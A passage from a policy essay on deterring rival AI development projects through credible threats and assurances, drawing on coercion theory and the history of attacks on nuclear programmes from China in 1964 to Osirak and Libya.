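*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to make such a threat more believable. One is for leaders to *tie their hands* by ensuring that they will lose something if they back down later. If a president promises on television to attack and would lose 30 in public support by breaking the promise, the loss from doing nothing is now 70, while the loss from attacking is still 60. The promise has given the president a reason to carry out the threat. Political scientists call the lost support an *audience cost*.

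Leaders can also *sink costs* by paying for something in advance, such as moving troops or bombers into position. If the government spends 20 on this, the money is gone whether or not it attacks, so it still faces a choice between losing 60 by attacking and 40 by letting the project continue. The spending works by revealing how much the government would lose if the project continued. A government that would lose only 40 would probably not have spent the 20, so the rival may conclude that the true figure is higher, perhaps 80. Both methods are costly signals, meaning acts whose cost a state with other intentions would not accept.

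Real military moves can combine the two. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) points out that mobilising costs money immediately but also improves the chances of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive later. In his model, a state may mobilise as a bluff, so even an expensive move doesn't prove that it means to fight. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more kinds of cost, those that fall due in instalments and those that the state can later reduce. In his experiments, all four kinds could make a threat more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when low.

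Fearon thought that leaders should generally prefer tying hands to sinking costs, despite the greater risk of war. Reiter argues that leaders do the opposite because they want to be able to stay out of a disastrous war. He finds that every alliance treaty signed since 1945 leaves its members some room to decide what to do. Even the North Atlantic Treaty requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary" if another is attacked. If Reiter is right, governments are unlikely to promise an automatic attack on any data centre that runs an intelligence recursion. They would probably use vaguer words, which a rival could take as a sign of doubt.

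Sinking costs is also difficult in AI. Secret preparations for sabotage send no signal. Missiles are visible, but the United States and China already have them for other reasons, so owning them does not show that either would use them over AI. A better signal would be a public sacrifice that makes sense only for a state that is serious about stopping the project. Slowing its own most dangerous AI research might qualify, because a state that wanted only to hold its rival back would not want to slow itself down.

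### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling saw how a leader could threaten a war that no sane leader would choose to start. The leader can create some risk of that war, for example by moving forces close to the enemy, where an accident or a misunderstanding could start the fighting. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, more often known as brinkmanship. Suppose a state would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war and 100 if a rival succeeded in AI. Starting a nuclear war to stop the project would be absurd, but an act with a 5% chance of leading to one has an expected loss of only 50 units. A determined leader might take that risk, and the rival might back down to end the danger.

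The usual example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which many scholars think the fear of accidental war helped make the Soviet Union retreat. Reiter disagrees, arguing that the crisis was much less dangerous than people believe, that states have never deliberately created a risk of accidental war to gain an advantage, and that accidental escalation to war has almost never happened since 1945. The last point is only limited evidence that the risk is low, because there have been few serious nuclear crises. If there had been twenty, each with a 1% chance of ending in war, there would have been an 82% chance of no war.

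The danger can also deter without anyone deliberately creating it. Lawrence Freedman, in an essay published alongside a reprint of *Understanding Deterrence*, describes the Cold War idea of "existential deterrence". Nobody had to explain how a war in Europe would lead to the use of nuclear weapons, because so many were deployed there that everyone could imagine some being fired in the heat of battle. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre would carry a similar risk. But that risk would frighten both governments, so it could discourage the attack as easily as it discouraged the developer from building.

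### Does past behaviour make a threat more believable?

The political scientist Daryl Press argues that a country's credibility in a crisis comes from "its power and interests" (quoted in Marquez, 2014, *Daryl Press in "The Atlantic"*). On this view, others will believe a threat that the country can carry out and has reason to carry out, even if it has bluffed before. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Press disputes politicians' frequent claim that a country must keep its word in one crisis so that others will believe it in the next.

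Much of Press's evidence comes from the 1930s. He finds that German leaders judged British and French threats by the military balance, believing them while it favoured Britain and France and dismissing them once it favoured Germany. If reputation mattered, German leaders should have taken the threats less seriously each time Britain and France gave way, which happened several times. Press finds a similar pattern in the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down, yet British and American officials came to believe its threats more as its power grew, though they still worried constantly about their own countries' reputations.

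The best-known evidence against Press is Hitler's 1939 remark that his enemies were "worms" he had seen at Munich, where Britain and France had let him take part of Czechoslovakia the year before. The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'* mentions the remark but sides with Press, because Hitler and his generals based much of their reasoning on military strength.

In defense of the reputation theory, War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth* argues that a country's past conduct shapes how determined others think it is, so it can affect their decisions even if it never appears in meeting minutes. This is a fair criticism of evidence drawn from what leaders said, but it also makes the theory harder to disprove. Harvey and Mitton's *Fighting for Credibility* uses American conflicts with weaker states to argue that past actions are central to decisions in a crisis.

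Mazarr largely agrees with Press but allows that recent dealings with the same opponent can matter. This seems the most sensible reading of the evidence. It suggests that Beijing would learn little from American wars elsewhere about how Washington would respond to a Chinese AI project, but might learn more from how Washington handled the last dispute over Chinese AI. However, neither country has bombed the other's data centres, so each would have to rely mainly on its estimate of the other's power and interests.

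### The hard case: bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres

Suppose China threatens to bomb American data centres unless the United States abandons an intelligence recursion. American officials could assess China's capability fairly well, because it depends on things they can measure. They know where the data centres are, and their intelligence agencies can count Chinese missiles, study their tests and estimate how many would get through. They might decide, as Mazarr does, that there are too many targets.

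Satellites cannot show whether China is willing to carry out a threat. To do so, Chinese leaders would have to attack a country that could destroy their cities in return. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a major direct conflict, and that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action. AI infrastructure is also so closely tied to the rest of the economy that an attack meant to be limited might look like the start of a wider war.

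Threats of denial are normally easier to believe than threats of punishment, because forces already in an invader's path will almost certainly fight. NATO's divisions in West Germany, for example, could have fought an invasion without first having to decide whether to cross a border. A state that wants to stop a foreign AI project by bombing it must start the fighting itself, on the rival's territory. Its threat is therefore as hard to believe as a threat of punishment, even though its purpose is denial.

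The best reason to believe China's threat would be its fear for its own survival if it did nothing. A huge prize for the United States would probably mean a huge loss for China, so the stakes that make the project harder to deter also make China's threat more believable. This helps only if American officials think Chinese leaders see the danger this way. Mazarr, however, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, in which case there may never be a day when war looks better to China than waiting.

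Delaney estimates a chance of about 60% that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, assuming it expected an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. That is well below the 91% that denial alone needed in the earlier example, and a six-month delay would not necessarily end the project. The estimate is one analyst's guess and the example's numbers are invented, but the comparison shows that a threat can be quite credible and still be insufficient.

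Graduated steps are meant to make threats of force more credible. Few officials would believe that a government might go straight from a diplomatic protest to an air raid, but they might believe an air raid was possible after watching the government impose sanctions and then disrupt part of the project. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that rules on AI become more credible when there is a range of responses, each with a clearly specified trigger. These responses range from cutting off chips through tariffs and embargoes to threatening military action. Each step requires the government to accept some loss or risk, which shows some resolve, and gives the target a chance to back down before the next one.

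Suppose, for example, that American officials think there is a 20% chance that China is determined to stop the project. They expect a determined government to take the first step 90% of the time and a bluffing one 30%. If China takes it, they should raise their estimate to about 43%. A second, equally informative step would raise it to 69%, and it would take two more to pass 91%.

Steps taken to back up a threat make it credible only if a bluffing government would hesitate to take them. An untraceable cyberattack that requires little sacrifice from China is almost no evidence of its willingness to launch missiles. According to MIRI's essay, teams playing the United States and China in tabletop exercises often covertly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both sides then carry on at a slower pace. These were only a few games, but they suggest that states may come to accept small attacks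 as routine.

Graduated threats also require options of intermediate severity. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, partly because AI will improve surveillance and security. The threatener would then have few options between economic pressure and missiles, and would have to rely on the threat its rival is least likely to believe.

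## Assurance: why stopping must be safe

A threat gives its target a choice between stopping and being harmed. If the target expects to be harmed either way, it has no reason to stop. Even if the gun is real, a robbery victim who believes the robber will shoot all witnesses may as well fight.

Every threat therefore needs an *assurance* that stopping will be safe. But the steps a state takes to make its threat more believable tend to make its promise not to punish a rival that stops less believable. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the *assurance dilemma* in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book *The Art of Coercion*. If a government moves bombers within range of a rival's data centres, for example, the rival may conclude that an attack is coming even if it stops.

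Pauly thinks the dilemma helps to explain why powerful states are so bad at coercion. Depending on how scholars count, American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time. These figures alone don't show that weak assurances are to blame, because states often resort to threats when the target is especially determined. Pauly's main evidence is a close study of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, all of which came under pressure to give up nuclear weapons programmes.

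He finds that targets have several reasons to doubt that compliance will save them. One is that the same punishment may be tied to several demands, so meeting one may not end it. South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. Another is that someone else, such as an ally of the threatener or a hostile legislature, may carry out the punishment. Targets also fear that a concession will expose secrets and invite new demands. In the 1990s Iraq admitted only what it thought its enemies already knew. Once Saddam Hussein concluded that nothing would end the sanctions, he told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

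All of these fears could arise over AI. China might halt an intelligence recursion and still face chip controls that Washington imposed for military reasons. A president might promise relief that Congress then blocks. And to prove that it had stopped, China might have to reveal the location and purpose of its data centres, which would give the United States a better list of targets.

### How the value of stopping changes the threshold

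The inequality in the previous section shows how much assurance matters. A state stops its AI project if its estimate of the probability that sabotage will end the project satisfies

p > (G − S) / (G + K + C)

As before, success is worth 100 (G), the investment at risk is 10 (K), and the rival threatens only denial, so C is 0. When stopping was worth 0, p had to exceed 0.91 for the threat to work. Now suppose the state expects that if it stops, it will be safe and share in the benefits of AI, so stopping is worth 40 (S). The threshold falls to 60/110, or about 0.55. The same threat now deters a state that thinks sabotage is only slightly more likely than not to succeed.

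If the state expects its rival to dominate it once it stops, S might be −50. The threshold becomes 150/110, or about 1.36, and no probability can be that high. Even certain sabotage would leave the state with −10, which is better than the −50 it would get by complying.

This result assumes that complying exposes the state to a danger that sabotage would not. That could be true if complying means admitting inspectors or giving up its defences. If the state would also be dominated after losing its project to sabotage, its loss from failure is 60 instead of 10 and the threshold is 150/160, or about 0.94, which makes deterrence possible but very difficult.

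A real government would be unsure how its rival would behave. Let q be the probability it assigns to being dominated after it stops. Suppose being dominated has a payoff of −50 and stopping otherwise has a payoff of 40. Then S = 40 − 90q. If q is 0.2, S is 22 and the threshold for p is about 0.71. If q rises above 0.56, the threshold passes 1 and denial alone cannot work. The threatener therefore has to keep q below some level, but it doesn't need the rival's complete trust.

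### Why power makes promises harder to believe

A stronger state is more likely to win a war, so its threats are easier to believe. For the same reason, it can make new demands after the target gives way. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that powerful states can offset this problem with a *reputation for restraint*, which they earn by keeping bargains and not pressing for more.

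They tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about a fictional crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatened "active measures" if Washington refused and promised peaceful relations if it agreed. Across respondents, the researchers varied which of the two powers, China or the United States, had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam or pressed for further concessions.

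Respondents rated their belief in the threat and the promise on five-point scales. Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.40 points and lowered belief in the promise by about 0.18. A record of restraint raised belief in the promise by about 0.34 points without noticeably lowering belief in the threat. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

Power still helped China on balance, since respondents were more willing to give way when it was stronger. But the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat much more convincing. Cebul and colleagues suggest that when everyone already believes a state's threats, more power might mainly make its promises less believable. The experiment did not test this, and members of the public reading a short story may not react as officials would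 in a crisis. Still, the results suggest that a state far ahead in AI would have particular trouble persuading a rival that stopping is safe.

### Libya: a promise that lasted eight years

Muammar Qaddafi's government began seeking nuclear weapons in 1970 and gave up the effort in December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq. In *They Will Laugh at Us*, his chapter on Libya, Pauly argues that the timing does not fit the claim, often made by American officials, that the invasion frightened Qaddafi into giving up.

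Libya believed American threats after American aircraft bombed the country in 1986 and hit one of Qaddafi's homes. But it kept its weapons programme because Washington wanted to overthrow him, and no concession could have satisfied that demand. In 1998, the United States and Britain began treating Libya's weapons and the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, as separate disputes. They offered to end United Nations sanctions if Libya surrendered two suspects in the bombing, while American sanctions stayed tied to the weapons. Libya handed over the suspects the next year.

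According to Libya's foreign minister, President Bush warned Libya through Algeria's president after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that the United States would destroy Libya's weapons if it did not give them up. Qaddafi took the danger seriously, yet within months Libya paid the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan at least $100 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges.

Secret talks on the weapons began in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Qaddafi feared that a confession would give his enemies a reason to attack. In October American and British intelligence seized centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya, but told the Libyans privately. Qaddafi's son later said this discretion had reassured his father, and Libya let in a team of experts within two weeks. The negotiators also kept the talks secret from Israel and from American officials who might have wrecked them.

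The deal was almost complete when American troops captured Saddam Hussein in December. Qaddafi then hesitated and asked for assurances that he would not be next, though fear alone should have hurried him along. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, spent half an hour on the phone with him, and on 19 December Libya announced that it would disarm.

Scholars disagree about how much coercion took place. *The Libyan Debate* (2017) points out that the Bush administration issued no explicit threats, set no deadlines and showed only moderate urgency. Pauly relies heavily on interviews and memoirs, and nobody knows what happened to the Libyan government's archives, so his evidence has gaps. He accepts that fear made Qaddafi more willing to gamble. The case is therefore better evidence that threats need assurances than that assurances could have worked alone.

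In 2006 Britain signed a letter promising not to use force against Libya's territory or political independence. The United States put no formal promise in writing. Five years later, during an uprising against Qaddafi, both countries joined an air campaign that helped to topple him, and rebels killed him. Memoirs of the American debate suggest that officials were thinking about a possible massacre and barely discussed the 2003 bargain. Only a few junior staff warned that countries such as Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons.

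Bush and Blair may have been sincere when they made their promise to Libya in 2003. It failed because new leaders faced a different problem and gave the old bargain little weight. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book, Pauly quotes North Korean statements from 2018 that cite Libya as a reason to keep nuclear weapons.

### The making and collapse of the Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme and accept closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. It did so only four years after Qaddafi's death, so one government's broken promise does not make every later promise worthless.

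Pauly attributes the agreement partly to how the Obama administration handled assurance. The administration separated the nuclear issue from Iran's missiles and foreign policy, specified which sanctions would end, and supported legislation that limited how far Congress could interfere. Iran also entered negotiations only after the prospect of an Israeli strike had receded, which suggests that stronger threats do not always bring agreement closer. Other explanations include the 2013 election of the more conciliatory Hassan Rouhani as Iran's president and the economic benefits of the deal.

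Iran's history also shows that threats can win partial concessions without assurance. In 2003, with American troops next door in Iraq, Iran scaled back its work on nuclear weapons even though nobody had tried to reassure it. But some of the work continued more secretly.

In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran and reimposed the sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. The deal had capped enrichment at 3.67%, and weapons normally use about 90%. The American withdrawal removed much of Iran's reward for holding back, though Iran's conflict with Israel was also a cause.

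Manara Magazine (2026), applying James Fearon's theory of bargaining to Iran, argues that once a state reverses its commitments, its later assurances lose their value. This is too strong as a general rule, because Iran signed the 2015 deal after seeing what happened to Libya. The argument is more convincing when a country is asked to trust a partner that has already broken its commitments to it. Iran has since had further reasons for distrust, including attacks on its nuclear sites and the American and Israeli strikes that killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei (Brown University, 2026).

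### Promising restraint with advanced AI

A government that halts its AI project under threat has to worry about what its rival will do with its own project. If China stopped while American companies continued, China's safety would depend on the United States not using a decisive strategic advantage against it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how Washington could credibly promise not to do so. They mainly want to prevent frightened rivals from launching a preventive war against the United States, but the same promise would raise S for a rival deciding whether to stop.

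Patell and Guest use *trampling* to mean using overwhelming AI power to threaten another country's survival. A promise not to trample faces what they call the *power-shift problem*. The United States has to make the promise now, while other countries can still punish it, but the promise has to hold after AI has made the United States far stronger. The *type-shift problem* is that a country's aims can also change. Voters may elect a different president, or the same president may become more ambitious once domination looks easy. Libya and Iran both suffered when American aims changed, even though the United States had not gained anything like the power that superintelligence might bring.

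The costly signals that make threats believable work less well for promises of restraint. Leaders could try to commit themselves by publicly pledging to respect other countries' sovereignty. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the breach.

Sunk costs are even less useful. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to the United States, and that an aggressive American government would gain another 100 by dominating its rivals afterwards. A restrained government would pay up to 50 for a signal that prevents the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 150, so it could match any signal the restrained government would send. Paying in instalments does not help, because the state owes the money however it behaves.

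Patell and Guest have more hope for *reducible costs*, which a state pays in advance and can recover by keeping its promise. The United States might place assets in escrow and lose them if it tramples a rival. In the example, the assets would have to be worth more than 100 to deter an aggressive government. Finding anything valuable enough is difficult because AI might produce so much wealth that a sum that looks enormous today would hardly matter.

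A more radical option is a *foreclosure guarantee*, an action that makes trampling difficult or impossible. The United States could build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or that have these abilities but refuse to use them against other countries. If rivals were certain of this guarantee, they wouldn't need to trust American intentions.

Nobody yet knows how to provide that certainty. Developers cannot reliably make AI systems refuse requests, and rivals would need to inspect the systems they know about and determine whether the United States has secret ones. An AI that refuses to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people then use to design them. It might also help build a successor without the same restrictions. Preventing this would mean locking in the behaviour of future systems, which could make mistakes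 impossible to correct.

### Measures that governments could start now

Patell and Guest also propose steps that need no major breakthrough. One is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their AI systems should behave. This would be inexpensive and public, and removing the text later would at least be a warning sign. But training does not always make a system follow its specification, and anyone with access to the model weights can undo some of it at little expense. Beijing would have little reason to assume that the American military was using the same version as everyone else.

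Mechanisms built into AI chips offer a stronger check, since they could in principle stop the chips from running systems with certain dangerous abilities. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might need several years of development, which is a long time if the shorter forecasts for superintelligence are right. Like other foreclosure guarantees, these mechanisms would not stop people from putting an AI's scientific discoveries to military use.

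Diplomacy can begin immediately, though private assurances are easy to give and so prove little. Its main advantage is that officials can keep meeting, every few months, and look for signs that the other side's aims are changing, which a single declaration cannot reveal. Washington can also learn from regular talks whether its promises are having any effect before a rival decides to attack.

Patell and Guest don't expect any one of these measures to be enough, but they argue that several together might be, because real rivals will be uncertain. Suppose Chinese officials see a 50% chance that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, a 50% chance that, if so, the United States will get it first, and an 80% chance that it would then trample China. The combined probability is 20%. If American measures halve the last figure to 40%, China is still far from convinced, but the combined probability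 falls to 10%. With 10% as q in the earlier example, the threshold for deterring China by denial drops from 0.71 to 0.63, which is a useful gain.

### Can a rival trust any such promise?

Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. They say American assurances of peaceful use would not comfort Russia. They would rather keep each side's project visible and vulnerable to sabotage, and use the resulting pressure to obtain inspections. Patell and Guest object that this argument dismisses assurance without considering how a state might deliberately build trust.

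Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument when one state is certain to gain overwhelming power. Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that expected the United States to gain such power and to want to use it. But a threat of sabotage also needs assurance. A government that gives up an intelligence recursion must believe that its rival will not start one and that saboteurs will leave its remaining AI projects alone.

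Mutual vulnerability could provide some of this assurance. If China stops but can still wreck an American recursion, it does not have to rely on an American promise. This works only if China keeps that ability after it complies and is willing to use it. The assurance would weaken just when China needs it if the halt left China further behind in cyber skills or if the American programme became much better protected.

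Secret sabotage also undermines assurance after a state has complied. If one of the state's ordinary training runs fails for no clear reason, it cannot tell whether its rival has broken the bargain, and may decide that it gained nothing by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter even when nobody can tell who is responsible, which may be true before a state complies.

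### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made at least one explicit commitment about AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither government had shown any wish to hand those decisions to a machine. It also does not restrict the development of superintelligence.

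The subject had become more urgent by September 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi. The full headline also advises against counting the two leaders out. Two days later, analysts warned in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

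Pauly's advice to keep demands separate would be hard to follow in these talks. When Washington announced its latest chip controls, it named nothing that Beijing could do to have them lifted, so Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that a concession on AI safety would bring relief. Washington could offer to relax a particular restriction in exchange for a particular limit on automated AI research, but Beijing would remember how often American chip policy has changed.

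Pauly also observes that a promise to lift sanctions is harder to make credible than a promise not to use force. Sanctions are usually already in place during negotiations, so a government has to act to remove them, whereas it can keep a promise not to bomb by doing nothing. A joint pause in the riskiest research would avoid part of this problem, because either country could resume if the other did. Each would still need a way to find out that the other had resumed in time to avoid falling too far behind.

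## Threats against technology programmes: the nuclear record

Governments have threatened and attacked each other's nuclear programmes since the Second World War, and no other technology offers as close a parallel to the contest over AI. Attacks have not always persuaded the target to stop, since a government whose reactor has been bombed may decide that it needs nuclear weapons more than it thought.

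### When the threat of preventive war deters

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, explain why the threat of preventive war sometimes keeps the peace and sometimes leads to a war over weapons that do not exist. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm, which a threat can influence. Earlier theories treated shifts in power as something that simply happens, as when one economy outgrows another.

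In an invented example, a strong state suspects that a weaker one wants a bomb. The weaker state would lose 10 by building the bomb and gain 40 by having it. In a preventive war, the weaker state would lose 60, whether or not it had a programme, and the strong state would lose 20. The strong state would lose 50 if its rival got the bomb.

If a strong state can see everything its weaker rival does, it will attack any nuclear programme it finds, because a war would harm it less than a nuclear-armed rival would. The rival knows this and does not build a bomb, so the threat works without a war. If a war would harm the strong state more than a nuclear-armed rival would, the threat would fail because the rival would not believe it.

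Suppose the strong state's intelligence agencies would find a real programme only with probability d, and it attacks only if they do. A secret programme is then worth 40(1 − d) − 60d − 10, or 30 − 100d, to the weaker state. This is negative whenever d is above 0.3, so even fairly poor intelligence deters the weaker state. If d is below 0.3, the weaker state gains by building in secret and revealing the bomb once it is finished.

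Suppose d is 0.2. The weaker state would certainly build if the strong state never attacked without evidence, and would have no reason to build if it always attacked, which would make the attacks pointless. Neither state can therefore afford to be predictable. The strong state is willing to attack without evidence once it sees a 40% chance of a hidden programme, because 40% of 50 is 20, the cost of the war. In equilibrium, where neither state can do better by changing its strategy, the weaker state builds about 45% of the time. When the strong state searches and finds nothing, it attacks half the time, and 60% of those attacks hit a country that has no programme.

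More effective attacks make such mistakes more common. If an attack had only an 80% chance of ending the programme, the strong state would want to be 50% sure before attacking, and 50% of its attacks without evidence would be mistaken, down from 60%. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in their own model. Their main historical case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

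An innocent state in this example cannot prove its innocence. If inspectors raised d from 0.2 to 0.4, the weaker state would stop building and the strong state would have no reason to attack on suspicion, even though neither had changed its aims.

### Which programmes states attack

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. One of the earliest targets was a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Nazi Germany's nuclear research.

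In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) assembled a dataset of all the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. The dataset is useful because it includes crises in which a government considered an attack and decided against it. Attacks and plans were more likely when the two states had already fought each other, when a highly autocratic government ran the programme, and when their foreign policies were far apart. Fuhrmann and Kreps did not find that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back.

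Fox and colleagues later reproduced Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate for past conflict from the original data and code, so the estimate is not the result of a calculation error. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied programmes in states without nuclear weapons, few of which could have done their attacker catastrophic harm, so their study provides little evidence about whether fear of retaliation would stop the United States or China from attacking the other.

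### China's first bomb, 1961–64

American officials spent more than three years discussing how to stop China from getting nuclear weapons, but ultimately allowed it. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s, and wondered aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities. His administration also asked the Soviet Union for help, but the Soviets refused.

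In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed forces, listed ways to make China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. The options included propaganda, a blockade, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. But Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, thought overt force "unrealistic", partly because China might sign under pressure and then break the treaty.

The argument for attacking weakened once officials analysed it. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. He expected China to start again, probably underground and behind stronger air defences, and thought it might retaliate against Taiwan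 or American bases.

American intelligence was also worse than officials realised. Analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, as other countries had for their first bombs, and mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They believed that the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, although it had produced its first satisfactory bomb material by mid-January 1964. On 26 August they predicted that China would not test a bomb that year, but it tested a uranium bomb on 16 October. A raid on Baotou alone would have missed the Lanzhou plant, where the uranium was enriched.

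Washington never made a clear public threat against China's nuclear programme, so we cannot tell from this case whether one would have worked. In September 1964 William Bundy, a senior State Department official, suggested hinting at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil an attack, stir fears of war and give Beijing a justification for building the bomb. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers chose to let China's nuclear test go ahead rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and the president agreed.

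If anything, earlier American pressure had encouraged the programme. Mao Zedong authorised it in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. A second crisis in 1958 and the deployment of American nuclear weapons on Taiwan convinced him that his decision had been right. The test did not bring the disaster Kennedy had feared, and Burr and Richelson suggest that it may have hastened the later improvement in relations between Washington and Beijing.

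The Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear forces in August 1969, while the two countries were fighting on their border. China soon agreed to border talks but kept its weapons. The episode is one of the few in which one nuclear power threatened another's programme. It suggests that such a threat may win a limited concession in a dispute without changing the target's mind about the weapons.

### Israel's attack on Osirak

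On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-supplied reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it began operating. The raid took less than two minutes and Israel suffered no casualties. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later claimed that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years, and American officials have often cited it as a success.

The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), doubts that the Osiraq reactor would have given Iraq a bomb. Even the most sophisticated design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Iraq expected to make roughly 2 kilograms a year, while outside estimates ranged from the CIA's 1 kilogram to Israel's 8. To make enough for one weapon, workers would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times.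 French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited regularly. If either group had noticed this activity, France could have cut off the fuel.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein rehabilitated Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors confirm that the reactor was in ruins while it secretly worked on enriching uranium. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, which Jafar expected to be ready by 1993 or 1994. At that point Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb.

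Iraqi sources later gave a similar account. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. According to a USC Dornsife article, the study described Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized". Reiter dates Iraq's ambitions to before the raid, because Saddam had told his scientists in 1979 to build a weapon, but agrees that the raid strengthened those ambitions. Braut-Hegghammer also finds that losing the reactor forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, although it was close to being able to build a bomb a decade later.

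Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett thinks the switch from plutonium to uranium caused a critical delay. Reiter replies that Iraq had not yet solved other problems, such as designing the explosive lenses that set off a bomb, so it would probably have had no weapon by 1991 even if Israel had not attacked.

The growth figures do not measure the effect of the raid alone. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb, and the programme sped up again after he invaded Kuwait. But the attack clearly failed to change his mind. Defeat in 1991, followed by years of sanctions and intrusive inspections, ended the programme.

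The raid alone was brute force, because Iraq could not have saved the reactor by complying with a demand. Prime Minister Menachem Begin then announced that Israel would not let any enemy acquire weapons of mass destruction, which turned the raid into a warning about future programmes. Saddam took the warning seriously enough to hide his next programme. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, he responded to a credible threat by making detection less likely.

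### South Korea and Taiwan

Threats have worked better when they came from a protector than from an enemy. South Korea began working on a bomb in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. It planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials found out and warned Seoul that the purchase endangered the financing of its next nuclear power station and its wider partnership with the United States. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Some related research continued for a few years, so the threat worked best against a project that Washington could identify.

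Taiwan began its own nuclear weapons programme after China's 1964 test. Under American pressure it agreed in the late 1970s to stop work on extracting plutonium, but later resumed it in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear research institute who had been spying for the CIA, fled to the United States with evidence. Washington then demanded that Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor, and Taiwan complied.

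South Korea faced a hostile North, Taiwan faced China, and both relied on the United States for weapons and nuclear fuel. If building a bomb lost them American support, they might have ended up less safe. American threats to withdraw that support were also easy to believe, because Washington could carry them out without starting a war.

The United States could also credibly assure both governments that they would keep its support if they stopped, which made stopping much better for them than continuing and facing severe punishment. Taiwan still broke its first promise, which shows that even a dependent ally may cheat if it thinks nobody is watching. Its programme ended only after a spy exposed it in 1988.

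### Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

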